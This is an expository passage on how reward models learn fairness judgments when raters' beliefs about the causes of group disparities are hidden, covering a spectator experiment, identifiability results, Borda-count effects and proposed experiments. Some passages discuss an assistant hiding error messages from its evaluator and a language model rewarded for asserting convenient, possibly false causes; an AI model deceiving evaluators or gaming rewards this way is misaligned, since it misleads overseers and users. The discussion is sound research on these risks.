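The definitions cover every value of z, but the experiment used only the two extremes. The spectators were 271 Cornell MBA students who took part during mandatory classes. They made decisions about pairs of online workers who had competed at encrypting words. In one pair the better performer had won (z = 0), and in another a coin toss had picked the winner (z = 1). A coin toss also picked the winner in a third pair, but half of any money the student took from the winner would be lost. The pairs came in random order, and students could move money in steps of 50 cents.

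The researchers used two methods to estimate how common each view was. In the first, they compared students who had started with different pairs, using only each student's first decision, as in the 60-country experiment. In the second, they used each student's decisions under both performance and luck.

| View | First decision only | Both decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | 9.9% | 6.5% |
| Keep-holdings | 23.2% | 15.3% |
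| Meritocratic | 22.6% | 28.7% |
| Unclassified | 44.3% | 49.4% |

The two sets of estimates do not differ significantly, but the students' individual choices show that a single answer can mislead. When luck decided the winner, 23 per cent of students left the winner's $6 alone, as someone with the keep-holdings view would. But a third of these students moved money when performance decided the winner, so they don't fit that view. Similarly, about a third of those who divided the money equally when performance decided the winner did something else when luck did.

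Almost half the students fit none of the three views, compared with a pooled estimate of 19 per cent in four representative American samples. The largest identifiable group, which Preuss and colleagues call "moderates", made up 19.5 per cent of all students. They moved more money when luck decided the winner than when performance did, but still left the lucky winner ahead. Another group, about 14 per cent, moved the same $1 or $2 in both cases. These students would look like equity raters in a prompt where luck caused half the gap.

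The researchers argue that most unclassified students chose deliberately. These students spent as long on their decisions as the others and passed an attention check at the same rate, and a sample of 167 undergraduates had a similar share of unclassified people. Still, about 12 per cent of the MBA students moved more money after performance than after luck, which none of the standard views predicts. If mistakes in the opposite direction are about as common, some of the moderates are probably meritocrats or others who made one.

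The moderates may also have doubted that the coin toss was the whole story. In their earlier experiment with coin tosses and multipliers, which did use intermediate values of z, Preuss and colleagues describe a spectator with two numbers. The share of the prize that the spectator considers fair for the worse performer is f, and the probability that the winner performed better is π. A spectator who minds errors in proportion to their square moves the share

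r = πf + (1 − π)(1 − f)

to the loser. If a coin toss decided the contest with probability z, the correct value of π is 1 − z/2. After a certain coin toss it is one half, and the formula then gives r = 0.5 whatever f is.

A single choice can't determine both f and the spectator's estimate of the chance that the better performer won. Of three spectators who each move 30 per cent of the prize, one might have f = 0.3 and be certain that the better performer won, another might have f = 0.2 and put the chance at 83 per cent, and the third might have f = 0 and put it at 70 per cent. Averages across people are ambiguous too. When coin tosses decided some contests, a rise of 10 percentage points in the chance that the better performer had lost increased redistribution by 3.7 points. If nobody but meritocrats responds to the cause, they could be 37 per cent of the population and want the better performer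 to have everything, or 62 per cent and want the worse performer to have a fifth.

The formula allows two explanations for a moderate who moves nothing after performance and $2 of the $6 after a coin toss. This student may think that even a lucky winner deserves a premium, or may have f = 0 and believe there is a two-thirds chance that the winner was also the better worker. Someone with the keep-holdings view, who moves nothing after a coin toss, would in this model have to be certain that the winner was better. The MBA experiment did not measure these beliefs.

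The study asked the second of its two cohorts what drives income inequality in the United States. Their explanations accounted for about 20 per cent of the difference in redistribution between moderates and meritocrats. This suggests that most of the difference has another source, although a student's view of the American economy is only a rough guide to what that student believed about two online workers.

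The experiment leaves out need. The student spectators knew nothing about how much either worker needed the money, so a student who goes by need might have assumed equal needs and divided the money equally. The experiment also involved individuals rather than groups, and the students accepted more inequality caused by luck than most Americans do. The method could be used with raters, but the percentages should not be assumed to apply to them.

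### Recovering values when beliefs are known

Separating f from π is a general problem. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, pointed out that people's choices may fit many combinations of preferences and expectations, and recommended asking people for their probabilities instead of assuming them. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey research on people who make a series of decisions, where the same problem arises.

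One solution is to know either the preferences or the beliefs in advance. For example, researchers inferred what professional tennis servers believe about their serves by assuming that the players want to win. Another solution is to observe the same person in two environments that work differently enough. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that this can determine a person's rewards up to a constant. Showing a rater the same gap with two stated causes is a simple version of this second solution.

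The closest results for reward models come from research on evaluators who can't see everything an AI system did. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. An evaluator who finds no message about the installation in the log has to guess whether the assistant never attempted it or hid the error from a failed attempt. The evaluator is more likely to prefer the log with the higher expected value under that guess:

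P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(β × (expected value of a − expected value of b))

Here β measures how consistently the evaluator picks the better option. With β = 1 and no uncertainty, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. A rater can't see the cause of a gap between two groups either, so the same mathematics applies to it.

Lang and colleagues prove that, if the developer knows the evaluator's belief model, which describes what the evaluator believes after each observation, unlimited comparisons determine the evaluator's values up to a constant and an ambiguity. The ambiguity is the set of changes that could be made to the evaluator's true values without changing any choice, and the resulting values are called feedback-compatible. The ambiguity is sometimes zero and sometimes large enough to make the learned values dangerous.

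The 70/30 example needs only two states, work and luck. Let g(work) be how much more a rater values 70/30 than 50/50 if the gap came from work, and g(luck) the same quantity if it came from luck. An equity rater might have g(work) = 2 and g(luck) = −2, and a keep-holdings rater might have 1 for both. Suppose the prompt doesn't state the cause, and the developer knows that both raters put the probability of work at 0.75. The expected advantage of 70/30 is

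- Equity: 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × (−2) = 1
- Keep-holdings: 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 = 1

Both raters will choose 70/30 about 73 per cent of the time, so the developer cannot tell them apart by repeating the prompt. Adding any amount to g(work) and subtracting three times that amount from g(luck) leaves this rate unchanged. For example, adding 1 and subtracting 3 turns the keep-holdings values into the equity values. A developer with only one prompt therefore cannot infer the rater's norm, even if they know the rater's belief about the cause.

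A second prompt removes the ambiguity if it changes the belief. Suppose both raters lower their probability of work to 0.25 after reading a sentence about luck. The expected advantage of 70/30 falls to −1 for the equity rater, who then chooses it 27 per cent of the time, but stays at 1 for the keep-holdings rater. With known probabilities p₁ and p₂, the developer has two equations for two unknowns, with a single solution whenever p₁ and p₂ differ. The rater doesn't have to believe the sentence completely, as long as the developer knows how far it changed the rater's belief.

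If the developer doesn't know the beliefs, different norms can again explain the same choices.

| Share choosing 70/30 when told "work", then "luck" | One explanation | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 73%, 73% | Keep-holdings, with any beliefs | Equity, and the probability of work stays at 0.75 |
| 27%, 27% | Equality, with any beliefs | Equity, and the probability of work stays at 0.25 |
| 73%, 27% | Strong equity, and the probability falls from 0.75 to 0.25 | Weaker equity, and the rater fully believes both statements |

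In the last row, both explanations involve equity, and the developer is unsure only about how strongly the rater holds it. This is the most favourable case for inferring norms from causes. A rater who switches in the expected direction probably goes by equity, unless the rater believes the opposite of what the prompts state or takes the sentence about work as a comment on B's need. A rater who doesn't switch is much harder to interpret.

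*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) extends the theory to evaluators who think in terms of features, such as whether a robot hand has grasped a ball. In an early experiment, evaluators watching a video sometimes thought a hand had grasped a ball when it was only in front of the ball. A developer who knew of this mistake could treat their approval as approval of grasping. In a fairness dataset, the features could be the scores for equity, equality and need, as in the norm-structured reward.

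Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if it leaves no ambiguity. A developer can make it complete by collecting more varied observations or by assuming more about the evaluator's values. In the two-state example, a developer who assumed that every rater applies equity, with g(luck) = −g(work), could solve for g(work) = 2 from the first prompt alone. But this would assume the norm that the developer wants to infer. Lang and Forré also note that many belief models can represent the same feedback. Good predictions alone therefore don't show that a belief model is correct.

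Lang and colleagues prove that, when there is no ambiguity, small mistakes about raters' beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) also analyses how errors in modelled beliefs affect a learned reward. Large mistakes can do more harm. Suppose the developer assumes that raters fully believe both statements, but the equity rater's probability of work is 0.9 when told "work" and still 0.6 when told "luck". The expected advantage of 70/30 is then 1.6 after "work" and 0.4 after "luck". The developer would conclude that the rater slightly prefers 70/30 even when the cause is luck, and might classify an ordinary equity rater as a moderate.

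The most pessimistic result is in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017), which shows that any values can fit a person's behaviour if a developer makes no assumptions about how values lead to choices. A rater who always picks 70/30 may want A to keep its holdings, or may hate that division and always choose the option they like least by mistake. More prompts won't necessarily show which is true, and preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because reversing both the values and the way the person pursues them gives an explanation of about the same complexity.

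Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that ruling out the perverse rater requires an assumption that observation alone can't supply, even though few developers would take such a rater seriously. For fairness comparisons, two modest assumptions would supply much of what is needed: that raters try to pick the division they think is fairer, and that a stated cause doesn't push their beliefs in the opposite direction.

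A developer can measure how much any remaining ambiguity matters. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing the output whose worst-case error is smallest across all the values that fit the feedback. Suppose the first prompt has ruled out every value in the two-state example except equity and keep-holdings. After work, the advantage of 70/30 is either 2 or 1, so an estimate of 1.5 is wrong by at most 0.5. After luck, the advantage is either −2 or 1, so the best estimate is −0.5 and could be wrong by 1.5. The data would therefore be fairly safe to use for answers about earned gaps but much less safe for answers about gaps due to luck.

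### An experiment to separate norms from beliefs

No study seems to have varied all the relevant features of a fairness comparison while measuring what raters believe. An experiment could do both with prompts about two groups in the same organisation, based on the 70/30 example.

| Feature of the prompt | Versions |
|---|---|
| Stated cause of the holdings | Work, luck, none |
| Needs | A 40 and B 60, or A 60 and B 40 |
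| Cause of the needier group's extra 20 units | Misfortune, own choices |
| Goal of the organisation | Production, good company, members' welfare |

Every version of each feature should appear with every version of the others, which makes 36 prompts. A language model could write four answers of similar length and tone to each prompt, recommending splits of 70/30, 60/40, 50/50 and 40/60. Each prompt then has six pairs of answers, which makes 216 comparisons. If 300 raters judged 24 comparisons each, every comparison would receive about 33 judgments. The groups' names should change from prompt to prompt so that raters don't simply repeat an earlier answer.

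Prompts need to vary the organisation's goal separately from the cause of the gap. Deutsch expected the goal to determine the norm, but it may also change what raters believe about the cause. If a prompt doesn't state the cause, raters may assume that a gap in a firm came from work and a gap among friends came from luck. An equity rater would then favour 70/30 in the firm and 50/50 among friends without changing norms. If the goal still changes raters' choices when the prompt states the cause and raters report the same beliefs about it, the result supports Deutsch.

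Each rater should see several versions, including both stated causes, because averages across raters can hide an individual's norm. Early answers may influence later ones, but the experimenters could check for this by analysing each rater's first comparison separately, as in the MBA study.

For every prompt, raters should also estimate the probability, from 0 to 100 per cent, that the larger holding came from work and the probability that the extra need was self-caused. Asking before the choice may make raters pay more attention to causes than usual, while asking afterwards may tempt them to justify their choice. The experimenters could randomly assign half the raters to each order and compare the results.

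Researchers could then fit three models to two-thirds of each rater's comparisons and test them on the other third, with no prompt appearing in both sets.

- The norm-only model gives each rater separate weights on equity, equality, need and keeping holdings. It takes stated causes at face value and uses one probability for everyone when the prompt states none.
- The belief-only model gives all raters the same weights, which may vary with the organisation's goal, but uses each rater's own reported beliefs.
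- The combined model uses separate weights and separate beliefs.

Testing on unseen choices matters because the combined model has more adjustable parameters than the others and will always fit the training data at least as well. In an earlier comparison of this kind, Knox and colleagues tested two explanations of how people judge short stretches of behaviour in a simulated task. One was that people add up the rewards in each stretch, and the other was that they consider how far it departs from the best possible decisions. The second predicted real people's choices better.

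| Result on unseen choices | View it would favour |
|---|---|
| Norm-only does about as well as combined, and belief-only does worse | Developers can label comparisons by norm |
| Belief-only does about as well as combined, and norm-only does worse | Raters disagree mainly about causes |
| Every model does clearly worse without the keep-holdings term | Three norms are too few |
| Beliefs improve predictions but are often wrong about documented causes | Developers should write the norm down |

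The last result requires some prompts about real groups, such as online workers whose output the experimenters have recorded. It would show that a reward model trained on the raters' choices would learn their factual mistakes, but not which norm a developer should write down.

The experimenters should decide in advance what counts as "about as well", and should repeat a few comparisons to measure raters' consistency. If raters make mistakes 10 per cent of the time, their answers to a repeated question will agree only 82 per cent of the time, and even a perfect model will predict only 90 per cent of their choices. A model that reaches 88 per cent would then be close to the limit.

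### Raters who disbelieve the stated cause

An equity rater who reads that luck caused the gap but still believes A worked harder chooses 70/30 under both stated causes, as does a rater with the keep-holdings view. An equity rater who thinks every gap comes from luck, whatever the stated cause, can look like an egalitarian.

Raters' reported beliefs help distinguish equity from the keep-holdings view. If a rater lowers the reported probability of work from 90 to 10 per cent after reading about luck but still chooses 70/30, they probably hold the keep-holdings view. If the probability stays at 90 per cent, the same choice fits equity. But a rater who wants A to keep its 70 units may report a belief in A's hard work only to justify the choice, so an unchanged belief is weak evidence for either norm.

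Researchers could detect partial disbelief by varying the luck statement, so that the prompt puts the chance that luck decided the holdings at 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent. An equity rater who fully believed each statement would reduce A's ideal share from 70 to 50 units as the stated chance rose. One who gave the statements half as much weight would reduce it by 10 units. A rater with the keep-holdings view would not reduce it at all, but neither would one who ignored the statements completely, so this test could not distinguish those two.

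Raters may also believe a statement but misjudge what it implies, as the American spectators did with multipliers. Prompts should therefore name the cause and state how much of the gap it explains. Raters would probably also doubt the statement less if they could check evidence for it, such as a record of each group's output.

Excluding everyone who reports disbelief would be simpler, but it could distort the results. In the United States, beliefs about the causes of racial gaps follow party lines, so this could remove far more raters from one party than the other. The combined model can keep the raters who report disbelief by using the beliefs they report.

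To interpret a rater's judgments about real groups, the developer could estimate the rater's norm from prompts about unfamiliar groups, where the rater has less reason to doubt the stated cause, and assume that the same norm applies to real ones. If the rater switches from 70/30 to 50/50 for "group A" and "group B" but refuses to switch for two racial groups, then on that assumption the rater disbelieves the statement about race. But the rater may instead apply equity to strangers and a harsher rule to a group the rater dislikes. The choices fit both explanations, and a prejudiced rater has an obvious reason to claim disbelief, which is more respectable.

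## What a reward model learns when causes are left unstated

Ordinary preference data contains neither stated causes nor raters' beliefs. A reward model trained on it still learns to rank answers, but the ranking depends on those unrecorded beliefs. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. This includes the rater's norm and their belief about why group A holds more than group B.

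Their example is an imaginary chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. The reward model has no information about income, so it learns to give low scores to answers about the grant. Most users benefit slightly, while poorer students lose advice they need to work out how to afford college.

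### Why the scores follow the Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, Bradley-Terry training with hidden context ranks answers by their Borda count. This is a voting rule named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed it in the eighteenth century. An answer's Borda count is its average rate of winning against the alternatives:

Borda(a) = average of P(a preferred to b) over the other answers b

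Here P is the share of all raters who would choose a over b, whatever their hidden context. When every answer is compared with the same number of other answers, adding up the win rates gives the same ranking as averaging them.

The theorem assumes the developer has unlimited comparisons and every pair of answers is equally likely to come up. It also assumes the model can give each answer any score, independently of the others. A small penalty on large scores keeps them finite when raters are unanimous.

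The proof depends on what is true when training has finished. If no small change to any score would improve the fit, and the penalty on large scores is negligible, then for every answer a

Σ sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ P(a preferred to b)

where both sums run over the other answers b. The left side is the total win rate that the model predicts for a, and the right side is the actual total. If the prediction were too low, raising r(a) would improve the fit. A higher score always means a higher predicted total, so the answers with the highest actual totals must also have the highest scores. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof along these lines and trace the equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who found it before Bradley and Terry did.

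Developers therefore adopt a voting rule when they choose a training method, even if they mean to stay neutral, as An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on the comparisons without a reward model, also follows the Borda count, according to *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025).

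### How equal division wins without egalitarians

Suppose the prompt in the 70/30 example leaves out why A holds more, and each rater prefers the division closer to their ideal.

| Raters | Share | Ranking of the divisions |
|---|---|---|
| Equity, assume work | 45% | 70/30, 50/50, 40/60 |
| Equity, assume luck | 35% | 50/50, 40/60, 70/30 |
| Need | 20% | 40/60, 50/50, 70/30 |

The summed win rates are

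- 70/30: 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.90
- 50/50: 0.55 + 0.80 = 1.35
- 40/60: 0.55 + 0.20 = 0.75

Equal division scores highest, although no rater holds the equality norm. Solving the equation above gives 50/50 a score about 0.63 higher than 70/30 and 0.84 higher than 40/60. The model therefore ranks 70/30 above 40/60, even though 55 per cent of raters prefer 40/60 when they compare the two directly.

No set of scores could reproduce all three win rates in this example. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that training then finds the scores whose predictions come closest to the actual choices on average, giving more weight to pairs that raters compared more often.

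Further training can turn a modest lead in score into a near-certain recommendation. Halpern and colleagues give an idealised formula in which training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β measures how hard the developer pushes the language model towards high scores. A language model that began by recommending the three divisions equally often would recommend 50/50 about 51 per cent of the time with β = 1, and about 94 per cent with β = 5.

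Suppose a new prompt states that the gap came from work, and all the equity raters believe it. Now 80 per cent of raters prefer 70/30 to 50/50, but a model that learned a single ranking without context still favours 50/50. A real reward model takes the prompt as input, so the new sentence might change its scores. But if no training prompt stated a cause, the model had no examples of how a cause should affect the scores.

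The Borda count does not cause the problem in the 45/35/20 case, because 50/50 wins both of its head-to-head votes. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the count can fail to select an answer that would win every such vote. In their example, one answer beats each of two rivals by 60 to 40, for a total of 1.2. One of those rivals still ranks higher, because it scores 0.4 against that answer and 0.9 against the other rival, for a total of 1.3.

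Many developers keep only the majority's choice for each pair before training, which amounts to counting the pairwise votes each answer wins. 50/50 wins two, 40/60 wins one and 70/30 wins none, so 70/30 finishes last even though most raters would choose it if they knew the gap came from work. Taking account of how strongly raters feel doesn't help. If a rater's dissatisfaction is proportional to the square of the error, the average loss is 200 for 50/50, 320 for 70/30 and 440 for 40/60. Each of these methods puts 50/50 first because 35 per cent of the raters have guessed the cause wrongly.

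Real training also departs from the theorem's assumptions. One model has to score every answer with the same parameters, and Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that this can lead it to rank one answer above another even when every rater prefers the second. The ranking also depends on which answers are included. If the data contained five wordings of 70/30 instead of one, and raters split evenly between them, each wording would total 2.90 and 40/60 would total 2.95, moving 70/30 from second place to last.

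Having people judge answers to their own prompts can also distort the results. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) warn in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that a hidden trait can then influence both the prompt and the choice. Suppose managers mostly ask about firms and assume that gaps come from work, while students mostly ask about groups of friends and assume that gaps come from luck. Their judgments would seem to show people applying different norms in different settings, as Deutsch proposed, even if the difference came from their assumptions about causes. Assigning prompts to raters at random would remove this bias, although the raters' beliefs would still be hidden.

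### Putting the cause in the prompt

The most direct remedy is to state the cause when collecting comparisons. If the equity raters believe it, the summed win rates become:

| Division | No cause stated | "Work" stated | "Luck" stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70/30 | 0.90 | 1.60 | 0 |
| 50/50 | 1.35 | 1.00 | 1.80 |
| 40/60 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 1.20 |

The reward model also has to use the sentence. If half the training prompts contain "work" and half contain "luck", a model that ignores the difference learns from the averages of the last two columns (0.80, 1.40 and 0.80) and would still rank 50/50 first.

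Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, tested whether models use added context when judging which of two answers is better. They had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 20,000 examples in which changing the context reverses the preference. For example, an essay in favour of pineapple on pizza could cover nutrition or economics, and the context determines which is better. Without the context, models could only guess which answer was preferred.

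When the context stated the criterion, models without special training chose correctly 68 to 93 per cent of the time, and a model trained on such examples did so 98.5 per cent of the time. When the context described the user's situation instead, the figures fell to 63 to 81 per cent for the models without special training and 96.2 per cent for the trained one. A stated cause is more like a situation than a criterion, because "A did 70 per cent of the work" supports a 70/30 split only for someone who judges by equity. A reward model has to learn that connection from the raters' choices.

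Several models ignored the context altogether and still mostly favoured good answers when Pitis and colleagues asked for bad ones to receive high ratings. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones probably follow instructions better. The examples were synthetic, and none of the reported tests concerned the cause of a disparity.

Users will still ask about gaps without stating a cause. Pitis and colleagues suggest scoring an answer under each possible context and averaging the scores, weighted by each context's probability. They prove that the error is at most the sum of the error from scoring answers wrongly when the context is known and the error from misjudging how likely each context is. A developer can reduce the first by stating causes in the training prompts, and the second by estimating the probabilities from evidence.

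Developers can also give the model information about the user instead of the situation. *EVALUESTEER* (2025) found that describing a user's values or preferred style improved the accuracy of reward models by 12.11 per cent overall, but even in the best setting accuracy was more than 25 per cent below the ideal. For fairness questions, a description such as "believes in rewarding hard work" would still leave out whether the user thinks group A worked hard.

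### Predicting a range of scores

A developer who can't add the missing context can at least try to detect its effects. In distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced, the reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. One version gives each answer a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and predicts that raters prefer a to b with probability

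Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²))

where Φ, like the sigmoid, turns any number into a probability. Another version spreads each answer's probability over ten fixed scores. A wide range suggests that something outside the model's input affects how raters judge the answer.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on HH-RLHF, in which raters judged some answers by how helpful they were and others by how harmless. They had GPT-3.5 relabel half the comparisons by the opposite standard, so that a model could not infer the standard from the prompt. They then measured how much of the variation in scores came from differences the model could see:

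r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average variance within answers)

The mean-and-variance version had an r² of 0.89 for helpfulness data alone, 0.77 for harmlessness data alone and 0.53 for the two combined. The lower r² for the combined data indicated hidden context, although the data contained nothing to identify the standard behind each choice.

The ranges can also make a reward model more cautious. The researchers collected 187 pairs of answers to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into causing harm. A standard reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer higher in 25.1 per cent of pairs. When the researchers compared answers by the low end of their ranges, the ten-score version did so in 13.4 per cent, and its accuracy on helpfulness was 2 points below the standard model's.

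This kind of caution would not solve the problem in the 45/35/20 case. The worst squared-error loss for any group of raters is 900 for both 70/30 and 40/60 but 400 for 50/50, so a cautious model would favour equal division even more strongly. The range for 70/30 also can't show why raters disagree, because it would be the same if the 35 per cent who assume luck were egalitarians.

The predicted ranges are also hard to interpret on their own. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number leaves the predicted choices unchanged. Means of 2 and 1 with standard deviations of 1 predict the same choices as means of 4 and 2 with standard deviations of 2. The rescaling doesn't affect r², but it can change which answers are selected by a rule such as "review any answer with a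 standard deviation above 1.5".

Fang and colleagues prove that the scale can be determined by adding two labels to each answer, one for whether it exceeds a low threshold of quality and one for whether it exceeds a high threshold. They report that these labels consistently improved reward models on four datasets where people's preferences diverge. For a fairness question, the thresholds might be "acceptable" and "clearly fair". Even with these labels, a rater who called a 70/30 split unacceptable could mean either that A was lucky or that B needs more.

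### Separate models for groups of raters

Training a separate reward model for each group of like-minded raters avoids the compromise, but the developer first has to find the groups. According to Halpern and colleagues, the developer cannot work out how many raters of each type there are from one comparison per rater, but can do so from two under mild conditions. A "type" here is a pattern of preferences over answers, which may not correspond to a norm.

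In the 45/35/20 case, a developer who grouped raters by their choices could recover all three groups perfectly and still misunderstand them.

| Favourite division | Share | Likely label | What the raters have in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70/30 | 45% | Equity | Equity and a belief in work |
| 50/50 | 35% | Equality | Equity and a belief in luck |
| 40/60 | 20% | Need | Need |

The developer would report three norms when there are only two. The separate models would predict choices on similar prompts perfectly, so an accuracy test would not reveal the mistake. It would appear only when someone from the "equality" group asked about a gap that came from work. The group's model would recommend 50/50, but this person would prefer 70/30. The developer could avoid the mistake by stating the cause in each prompt and grouping raters by their choices under both causes, provided the raters believed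 the stated causes.

Asking raters the same question twice doesn't solve this problem, though it does help to separate lasting disagreement from carelessness. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that an even split in anonymous choices is compatible with several situations. Every rater may be choosing at random, half may firmly prefer each answer, or everyone may be indifferent. Repeated questions help because

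disagreement between raters − disagreement of raters with themselves = τ / 2

where τ, which runs from 0 to 1, measures lasting disagreement. Letting raters abstain shows how many have no preference.

In the 45/35/20 case, the probability that two randomly chosen raters disagree about 70/30 versus 50/50 is 2 × 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.495. If every rater makes the same choice when asked again, τ is 0.99. Saravanan and colleagues' decision rule would then recommend personalising the answers, unless many raters had abstained. Each user would get a division that suits their guess about the cause, even though documenting the cause would settle most of the disagreement. Saravanan and colleagues do not claim that all lasting disagreement reflects different values, and they tested their results only on synthetic data.

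The case for separate models also has little experimental support so far. In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) simulated 60 raters who preferred concise, detailed or technical answers. They collected 971 comparisons from these raters, divided them into three clusters and trained a reward model on each cluster. Accuracy rose from 46.9 per cent with a single model to 67.9 per cent with separate ones, and the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points.

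The single model was a weak baseline, since a coin toss would have been right half the time. The clusters matched the true groups only partly, scoring 0.443 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The simulated raters differed only in taste. A rater who likes short answers doesn't need to guess at a fact outside the answer, so the experiment could not test whether the method separates beliefs from norms.

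Grouping people by demographic traits avoids having to find clusters. *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* (Li, Fang et al., 2025) compared reward models across nine attributes, including age, gender and ethnicity, and found significant differences in how well the models agreed with different groups. It also proposed a method to reduce these differences. But a demographic group can share a belief as easily as a norm. If older raters more often chose 70/30, a separate model for them might preserve a common assumption about who works hard.

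### The reward for asserting a convenient cause

If the prompt leaves out the cause, an answer can supply one. Suppose equity raters believe any cause an answer states, and compare that answer with ones that state none. Adding "A did 70 per cent of the work" to the 70/30 answer then raises its total from 0.90 to 1.60. Adding "A was simply lucky" to the 50/50 answer raises its total from 1.35 to 1.80, the highest available.

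None of these totals depends on the true cause. A language model trained on such rewards would earn the most reward by claiming that luck was the cause, even if records showed that A did most of the work. If only half of the raters who assumed the cause was work accept that claim, the 50/50 answer's total still rises to about 1.58. The reward model could learn this pattern from any dataset in which some answers assert causes that raters cannot check. The assistant in Lang and colleagues' example, which can hide error messages from its evaluator, has a similar incentive.

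Stating the cause in the prompt should weaken the incentive, because raters can see when an answer contradicts it. But most real gaps have several causes, and an answer can leave out the ones that don't suit its recommendation without saying anything false. A written norm of equity has the same weakness if the reward model takes the cause from the answer instead of from independent evidence.

Siththaranjan and colleagues note that raters can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences under the Borda count. Misreporting can also backfire. If the 45 per cent who want 70/30 pretended to like 50/50 least, 40/60 would win with a total of 1.20.

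Siththaranjan, Pitis, Gopinadh and their colleagues examined how reward models score existing answers, not whether language models learn to assert convenient causes. Fang and colleagues trained language models on their rewards, but used general preference data instead of questions about fairness between groups. A direct test could use groups of workers whose output had been recorded. Experimenters would train a language model on comparisons that leave out the cause, then check whether it cited luck as the cause more often than before training in cases where the records show the cause was work.
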